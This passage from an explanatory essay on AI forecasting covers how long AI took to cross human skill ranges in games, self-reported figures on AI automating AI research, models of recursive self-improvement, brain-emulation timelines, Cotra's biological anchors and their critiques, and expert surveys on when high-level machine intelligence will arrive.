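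Human brains have nearly the same design, which makes the argument plausible. But AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to build and would be hard to improve. People differ partly because each carries slightly harmful mutations, so these differences are weak evidence of how much work an engineer would need to move from one level of intelligence to another.

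AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology and the future of AI, also collected dates for single skills. Chess has the most useful scale, the Elo rating, in which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten times as many points as the weaker player. A beginner has a rating of about 800. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached that level in 1957, although the early figure comes from a chart without clear sources. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating of 2851.

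Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov falls inside that period, because winning one match does not show that a machine is stronger overall. Programs kept improving after 2006, and by July 2020 the best one was rated 3558, compared with 2882 for the highest-rated person in history. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from separate groups of players, but a 676-point gap would mean the program scores about 98% against that person.

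AI also took decades to cross the human range in other games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates about 38 years for draughts, and Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates about two decades for that strategy computer game. Progress was much faster in image recognition. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), a network with an error rate of 15.3% beat the typical untrained person in 2012, and in 2015 another reached 4.5%, slightly better than a trained person's 5.1%. The untrained group had only five people, whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%.

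| Skill | Beginner level | Top or trained human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | about 20 |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Go shows why the human level a system starts from matters. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that combined neural networks with search, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. One expert in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) ranked Deep Blue higher for absolute performance because it had beaten the world's best chess player. The same expert thought superhuman Go was probably within reach.

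In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest Go players, by four games to one. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. It beat the version that had faced Lee by 100 games to none, according to *Insightful AI facts*, and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had faced Ke.

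Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses the last result to estimate when Go programs became superhuman. The October version won 89 games out of 100 against the May version, which is odds of about eight to one. If the May version's odds against Ke had been only one to eight, or one win in nine games, the October version would have been about his equal. The May version had just beaten him, so the October version was almost certainly stronger than any person.

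Machines needed more than thirty years to get from beginner to champion at Go, but only 19 months to get from beating a European champion to beating the top-ranked player. Someone who took the first win over a professional as the warning would have had very little time, rather than the decades, most of them uneventful, that followed the first win over a beginner. The final stretch is not always fast. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it.

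### Why games may be a poor guide

The range of human skill at a game depends largely on practice. A chess beginner and a grandmaster may have been equally clever as children, but the grandmaster has since studied the game for twenty years. A machine that progresses from beginner to grandmaster level has made up for that study as well as for any difference in ability. AI Impacts suggests that training may have less effect on general intelligence, in which case the human range would be narrower and machines would cross it faster.

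Games also have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result, as AlphaGo Zero did. Medical trials and government policy, like the research decisions discussed earlier, lack such quick feedback, so progress there could be slower than in Go.

Some games limit how well anyone can play. In 2007 researchers worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position in draughts, and no intelligence can do better than that against perfect play. Other fields may have similar limits. Weather forecasts, for example, quickly lose accuracy because tiny measurement errors grow. A machine could therefore be as good as possible at some tasks without being far better than people.

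The most important difference is that a better chess program did not help its programmers write the next one. They worked at their own pace, with whatever computers they could afford. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and estimates based on past crossing times could be far too long.

### AI systems that do AI research

Most of the evidence on how hard this step is comes from AI companies, which have the internal records but also an interest in how the results look. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI systems are speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The figure that got the most attention was Anthropic's own report of how much of its code its Claude models write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80%, and The Decoder's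 *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives over 90%.

Writing code is only part of the work. As Claude wrote more of it, people had more to check, and The Next Web reports that human review became the new bottleneck. Engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic used a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work, and the company found no sustained doubling in the speed of progress.

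Those two findings are consistent. If 26% of the work had previously taken 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The speedup could be larger if AI tried many more ideas than people had time for, which Amdahl's law leaves out, or smaller if its work needed a lot of correction.

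OpenAI's figures show how quickly researchers have adopted these systems. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The figures are again self-reported, and they measure how much researchers use AI, not how much of the resulting work is useful.

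Outsiders have questioned how much can be concluded from such numbers. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. Even METR's independent assessment, described earlier, was hard for outsiders to check.

### When improvement feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would be able to design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not, because each discovery may make the next one harder, or some part of research may depend on something AI can't supply.

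Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of given ability. By one simple measure it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It changes how hard further improvements are to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps to find them. Economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any extra outside help if

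a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the discovery of further improvements, b is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and c is the effect of capability on discovery. We multiply b and c because efficiency also affects discovery indirectly, through capability. With the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total a + bc is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

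Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A rough calculation from engineers' reported gains gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, compared with about four times at 15%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

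This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the condition concerns percentage growth with outside resources held fixed. In the 17-year example above, the machine's yearly gain rose from 0.2 to 1.1, but its percentage growth fell from 20% to 11%, so it would fail the condition and still reach superintelligence fairly soon. Real companies also keep adding staff and computers, which the condition leaves out.

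The calculation is also very uncertain because it depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Two members of the team write in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the least certain quantity is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want companies to publish more, particularly about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows internally and what share of technical advances AI produces.

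Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop even after it passed the threshold. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million brilliant suggestions are of limited use to a company that can test only a thousand. AI may also run short of good data, or still depend on people to judge which projects are worthwhile. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, which suggests that judgement could be a serious constraint. Nathan Lambert expects such friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that adding agents increases repetition and loss.

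Others expect the feedback loop to make growth accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity here means infinite growth, which is impossible in reality, so the result indicates only very fast growth until something outside the model stops it. This doesn't contradict the 9% estimate, because the simulation starts with full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved.

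Fast progress could also fail to produce superintelligence if it is too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI could become excellent at speeding up its own training without improving much at law or medicine. This seems a real possibility given how uneven today's systems are, though a system that good at AI research might also work out how to fix its other weaknesses.

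Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50% of that research. Anthropic's 26% isn't directly comparable, since AI can lead work that people still have to finish. But progress in automating AI research could provide an earlier warning than waiting for AI to match all human abilities, which may happen late or never.

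### If the human-level network is a copied brain

A brain emulation would start with different advantages. Its owners could copy it as soon as it worked. Suppose an emulated engineer spends five years learning a speciality and the owners then make 1,000 copies. They get 1,000 trained specialists at once, while a university would have to teach 1,000 people separately. The main limit would be hardware, because each copy would need many thousands of chips.

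Emulations might also run faster than people, though perhaps not by much. A detailed model might update every neuron once every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At five times human speed, the computers would have 20 microseconds to calculate each step and exchange the results. At 100 times, they would have one microsecond, which is about how long a single message takes to travel between chips and back. Present hardware might therefore run emulations at about five times human speed, and much higher speeds would need a simpler model or specialised machines.

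A thousand copies of a human-level network, each running at five times human speed, could do 5,000 years of human work in a year. This might count as two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective. The third, quality, means better thinking. A thousand copies of one engineer would have the same knowledge and blind spots, at least at first, and might all get stuck on the same problem. They would also have to wait for experiments. By Amdahl's law, if physical tests that nobody can speed up take 10% of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinkers could finish it at most ten times faster.

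Improving the quality of an emulation's thinking would probably be much harder. Developers of a trained network can make it larger, change its design and train it again. An emulation's abilities depend on the arrangement of one particular brain, and adding a billion neurons would not help unless they were usefully connected. Small chemical changes in a living brain can alter memory and mood, so careless editing could easily produce a confused or disturbed mind.

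Bostrom was more optimistic. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he expected progress to become easier once human emulations existed, because researchers could then modify software instead of scanning tissue. They could change one copy, compare it with the original and discard it if the change failed, which is impossible with a biological brain. If emulations are conscious, this would be a terrible way to treat them. Bostrom also expected gains from organising many copies in new ways, with diminishing returns eventually.

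How much people could redesign an emulated brain depends on whether Hanson or Byrnes is right. If Hanson is right that people can copy a brain cell by cell without understanding it, they will have a working mind but little idea of how to improve it. The first emulation could then give years of warning before anything far more intelligent developed from it. If Byrnes is right that copying a brain requires understanding it, the makers would already know something about which changes might help, though brain-inspired AI would still be much easier to redesign than an emulation.

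## Forecasts that start from the brain

A human-level network could be a warning that superintelligence is coming, but people can't plan around the warning without some idea of when to expect it. Some forecasters have tried to estimate a date from the brain. Those interested in copying a brain list the technologies that an emulation needs and estimate when each will be ready. Others, interested in matching the brain's performance, estimate how much computing it does and when developers will be able to afford that much.

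### Dating a brain emulation

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap, the computer was the part of an emulation whose arrival was easiest to predict, because hardware had improved steadily for decades. A computer's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as multiplying two numbers) it does per second. For each level of biological detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the speed a human emulation would need and the year in which $1 million would buy a computer that fast if the hardware trend continued.

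| What the model represents | FLOP/s needed | Year a $1 million computer could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send each other spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| The detailed electrical behaviour of each cell | 10²² | 2033 |
| The proteins in each cell | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

The dates span almost a century because nobody knew how much of this detail matters to a working brain. The earliest date was also too optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

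Sandberg later built a model that drew random values for the unknowns, including the pace of progress, and calculated when an emulation would become possible. Over many runs, the median date was 2064.

Emulation is possible only when the last of the technologies it needs is ready, so its date is later than the separate dates for each technology suggest. Suppose hardware, scanning and neuroscience each have an even chance of being ready by 2050. If their progress is independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight (0.5³). Each would need a 79% chance for the overall chance to be even. In practice their progress is partly linked, since a surge in funding for emulation would speed up all three, so the true chance would be between one in eight and one in two.

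Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives a more recent estimate in his essay for Asimov Press. He expects that researchers could accurately emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows for the mouse taking ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. That could move the human date to the 2060s or even the 2090s, a range that includes Sandberg's median.

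Schons doesn't think hardware is the main obstacle. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a *C. elegans* worm has, but there is still no good emulation of the worm. A forecast based on hardware alone would have been wrong by about forty years. Researchers lack the measurements they need to set each model neuron's properties correctly.

It is hard to predict how fast people will learn to collect these measurements. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons thinks that, after three advances in imaging and tracing neurons, it could take about five years and $100 million. An unexpected difficulty could just as easily delay the work. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process much, because so much of the work is physical.

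### Counting the brain's operations

A forecast of performance needs an estimate of how much computing the brain does, but it doesn't need a brain scan. The roboticist Hans Moravec started his estimate with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that begins processing what we see, because programmers had already written software for a similar task.

According to Moravec, the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. His experience with robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. In 1997 he multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988) he had estimated 10¹³, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before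 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats this as a forecast of strong AI in 2010. Several readers objected that Moravec had predicted only when the hardware would be available, and that in his book he expected machines to surpass people over about half a century. One added that Moravec thought the research could properly begin only once there was enough computing power.

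By 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could do more than ten trillion operations a second, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person, or whether that speed was enough.

Another approach is to count events inside the brain. Joe Carlsmith used several methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. The simplest, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains it, multiplies about 10¹⁵ synapses by one spike per second and one operation per spike to get 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All three inputs are uncertain. The result falls to 10¹³ with 10¹⁴ synapses and one spike every ten seconds, and rises to 10¹⁷ with 10¹⁵ synapses and 100 operations per spike. Carlsmith's range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough for a computer to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

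Carlsmith's method counts activity in the brain, and could include a great deal that a computer would not have to copy. Counting every time a transistor switches in a pocket calculator would similarly give a far larger number than counting the calculations it does. Moravec avoided this problem by estimating what the retina achieves, but he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work for its size. Both of his figures fall within Carlsmith's range, but this is only slightly reassuring because the top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom.

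### The computation in a lifetime

The speed of a brain is a guide to how much computing power a finished machine might need. Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it, because the network has to process an enormous number of examples. The most obvious biological equivalent of training is growing up.

Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore does

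10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 32. This is the simplest compute anchor, a biological quantity used to estimate what AI will need. If a network learned as efficiently as a person, 10²⁴ FLOP of training might be enough for human-level ability.

Developers have already passed this lifetime figure. Google used about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, by the research group Epoch AI. The group estimates that later models took more, with about 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure. Even if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

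GPT-4 scored 27% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised for AGI. So a human lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to produce strong AI with the training methods used so far. This rules out the most optimistic forecast based on the brain.

It doesn't show that the estimate of the brain's computation was wrong, or that strong AI needs more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A network starts with random weights, while a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. People also learn from much less data. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 32 years would hear about 230 million, whereas developers train language models on trillions. A better learning method might need no more computation than a child does, but we can't infer from GPT-4 or Grok 4 how soon anyone will find one.

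### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn such comparisons into a date is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), which Cotra defined as AI with effects at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. Her calculation assumes that a single large model would be enough. Such a model would probably have to be about as capable as a person.

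She first estimated how much computing the finished model would do. She started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. As part of the evidence, she compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, such as a program that plays StarCraft with a honeybee. Astral Codex Ten reasonably asks what it could mean for those two to be equally impressive.

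Next Cotra estimated the size of the network. Existing networks did between 1 and 100 operations per weight each time they processed an input. To keep up with human speech, reading and reactions, a model might have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per weight per second. She chose about 30, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have roughly 3×10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

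The cost of training then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, here 10¹⁶. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. KPᵅ is the number of such periods that training requires, which grows with the number of weights, P. (K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier networks.)

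The horizon is easiest to see with examples. Someone pulling the lever of a slot machine learns the result in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. With a horizon of one second, Cotra's formula gives about 10³¹ FLOP, which implies around 10¹⁵ periods of training, or three for each weight. With a horizon of a day, the same network would need 86,400 times as much, almost 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from a second to several years plausible. A model that answers customers' calls could probably learn from short exchanges, but one that runs a long project might not. (This isn't the same as METR's time horizon.)

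She therefore used three versions of the network estimate, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors. The evolution anchor assumes that AI developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. If 10²⁰ of them were alive at any given time, each doing 10⁵ FLOP/s, they did 10⁴¹ operations in total. The estimate treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many weights as there are bytes in human DNA, about 750 million, and a horizon of years.

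| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A network learns roughly as a person does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
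| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Developers must match the computation of all earlier animals | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's list swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, but in both lists the three networks' weights add up to 65%. The last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

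Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the result of the simple multiplication. She raised the estimate partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than nature. She also thought that if the unadjusted figure were right, a project as large as the StarCraft program would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI, and it hadn't. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend more on her judgement than on biology.

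### From computation to a year

To get a date, Cotra had to estimate when someone could pay for all this. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. She expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
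- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

If falling prices and better algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, each would halve it eight times by 2040. Those sixteen halvings would reduce $10¹⁶ to about $150 billion. The largest budget would have doubled seven and a half times since 2025, to about $180 billion, so someone could afford the run in about 2040.

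A requirement a thousand times larger would need about ten more halvings, which would take about eight years if spending kept growing or 12.5 years if it stopped. Anchors that differ enormously can therefore give fairly similar dates. Combining the anchors, Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalls that this was close to her overall view at the time.

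Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested the model by changing several assumptions at once. He moved weight between the anchors, cut the maximum spending to a tenth of Cotra's figure, and assumed that prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The result looked robust, but some of his changes moved the date later and others moved it earlier. Later events showed that a test changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would have been more revealing.

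### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky considered the whole method worthless. He argued that the computation strong AI needs depends on how much people know about building it, and that we can't infer from the brain what they will know in 2040. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that strong AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that a machine will differ from a brain in its use of computation as much as in its use of energy, so matching the brain's computation is no better a basis for a forecast than matching its power consumption.

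He pictures the date as the point where the available hardware, which rises over time, meets the hardware required, which falls as knowledge grows. Forecasters can estimate the first fairly well but have no good way to estimate the second. He says Moravec spent his effort on the first, which was easy to measure.

Cotra did account for falling computing requirements, through her estimate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replied that progress doesn't consist of doing the same thing with slightly less computing each year. If it did, someone with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with many layers. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because there was no standard way to use that much computing in a single model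 and get better results.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median was thirty years away. Decades earlier, the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky suspected that "thirty years" simply sounds reasonable to forecasters, who then adjust their assumptions until they get it.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra was estimating when one very expensive method of building transformative AI would become affordable, not predicting how people would actually build it. If someone finds a cheaper method first, transformative AI will come sooner, so her estimate is a rough upper limit on the arrival date. Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when data or regulation might cause delays, and too pessimistic about later decades,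 when people would probably have found another way.

This is a good answer if the expensive method would work, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at around the level one might expect of GPT-4. In that case, the date when developers could afford a brain-sized network would not be an upper limit.

Karnofsky wasn't impressed by Platt's joke either, because he thought past forecasts fitted it only loosely and his own median was forty years away. He also defended Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020. He argued that for someone who expects transformative AI around 2060, that guess is much better than the common view that such AI was nowhere in sight. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it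 useful.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a different defence in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas. She asked whether any realistic amount of computing power would let ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, compete with GPT-3.

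Chess provides some evidence for both of them. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her report, compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost of winning that championship to about a fiftieth, and modern hardware would have cut it to less than a thousandth. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But algorithms mattered more for reaching the level of 2015 programs, because the old algorithms could not make good use of so much extra computing. Whether hardware or algorithms mattered more depends on the level of play, and nobody knows which comparison is right for strong AI.

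In his dialogue, Yudkowsky conceded to an imaginary opponent that if biology gives no information about the date, it also can't show that Cotra's date was too late. He said that the method was uninformative and that he had other reasons to expect AI sooner.

### What happened to the 2050 forecast

By 2026 many forecasters thought 2050 was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, Alexander gives the usual range of forecasts as the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander asks how a report that got so much right could have been so far off.

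He relied on John Crox's review of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had added the effect of AI on AI research to Cotra's method, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. The measured figure was about 200%, a tripling every year.

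Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it, grew 10.7 times a year, while the models had assumed 3.6 times. Faster progress in algorithms explains roughly three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and somewhat faster growth in hardware explains the rest. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to cover at the assumed rate and about 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

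Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly practise a task that no machine can do yet. But matching a 2012 image network had become an easy task. Alexander says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where people have already found the obvious improvements.

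The anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that the result hardly changes if one keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. He also cites Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had criticised Cotra for using fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If she had used a range for each, her model would have given more probability to very early dates.

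Alexander finds this fairly encouraging, since he thinks a sound method failed mainly because of one bad number. The opposing view is that the method itself was wrong, since nobody in 2020 could have known which number to correct. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is only slightly wrong. If five guesses are each out by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically out by a factor of about five. But the errors may not cancel if one guess measures something irrelevant. On this view, a model that gives weight to the computation done by nematodes is already measuring something irrelevant, and averaging it with other doubtful estimates only hides the problem.

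Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late and that the weakest part of the forecast was how fast knowledge would reduce the computation required. But so far he has been wrong about large networks, which kept improving well beyond GPT-4. Developers did change their methods, using much more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. Cotra's model left out the computation used in answering because it counted only training. Alexander doesn't think these changes amount to the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. They at least show that "algorithmic progress" can cover many different things, some of which no one had thought of when the forecast was made.

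Alexander's correction is also less successful than it seems, because he judges the new date of 2030 by its agreement with what other people now expect, and they could all be wrong. The growth rates have been measured, but not the amount of computation that strong AI requires.

Training runs in the coming years should test at least some of the anchors. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year after 2020, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, yet Grok 4 was not strong AI. If effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, the largest training runs will pass her median for short-horizon networks in about 2028 and for medium-horizon networks in about 2030.

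## Forecasts from surveys, crowds and measured trends

Some forecasters ask AI researchers when strong AI will arrive, pool the predictions of many people, or extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do. None of these methods requires a guess about how much computation strong AI needs.

### Early surveys of experts

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011) reports when they expected AI to pass a Turing test, handle third-grade schoolwork, do Nobel-quality research and surpass humans. Most expected human-level AI within decades. They mostly agreed that superhuman AI would come last, but disagreed about the order of the other three. A machine that could do Nobel-quality research before it could hold a convincing conversation would not pass through human level the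 way a growing child does. People at an AGI conference are probably more hopeful about AGI than most researchers, so their views on the order are more interesting than their dates.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, which they reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Just under a third of the people they invited replied (170 people). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

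Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most, and let people choose several. Just under half chose cognitive science, about 40% artificial neural networks and 29% whole brain emulation. Of the respondents from AGI conferences, 46% chose emulation, but none of those from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did. The question was about contributions, so the answers can't show that anyone thought a particular approach was necessary. Most of these experts did not pick neural networks, only a few years before networks became the dominant approach in the field.

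The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years, and a 75% chance within 30 years. So most respondents expected the step beyond human level to take years or decades, though they had no human-level machine to judge by.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers similar questions four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the third survey, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that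 science would continue without major disruption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047.

The average can hide wide disagreement. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%, although nobody believed the odds were even. The 2023 survey had a narrower margin of error than the previous one only because more people took part, and their individual answers were still very far apart.

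The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the survey's forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

| Survey taken in | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
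| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

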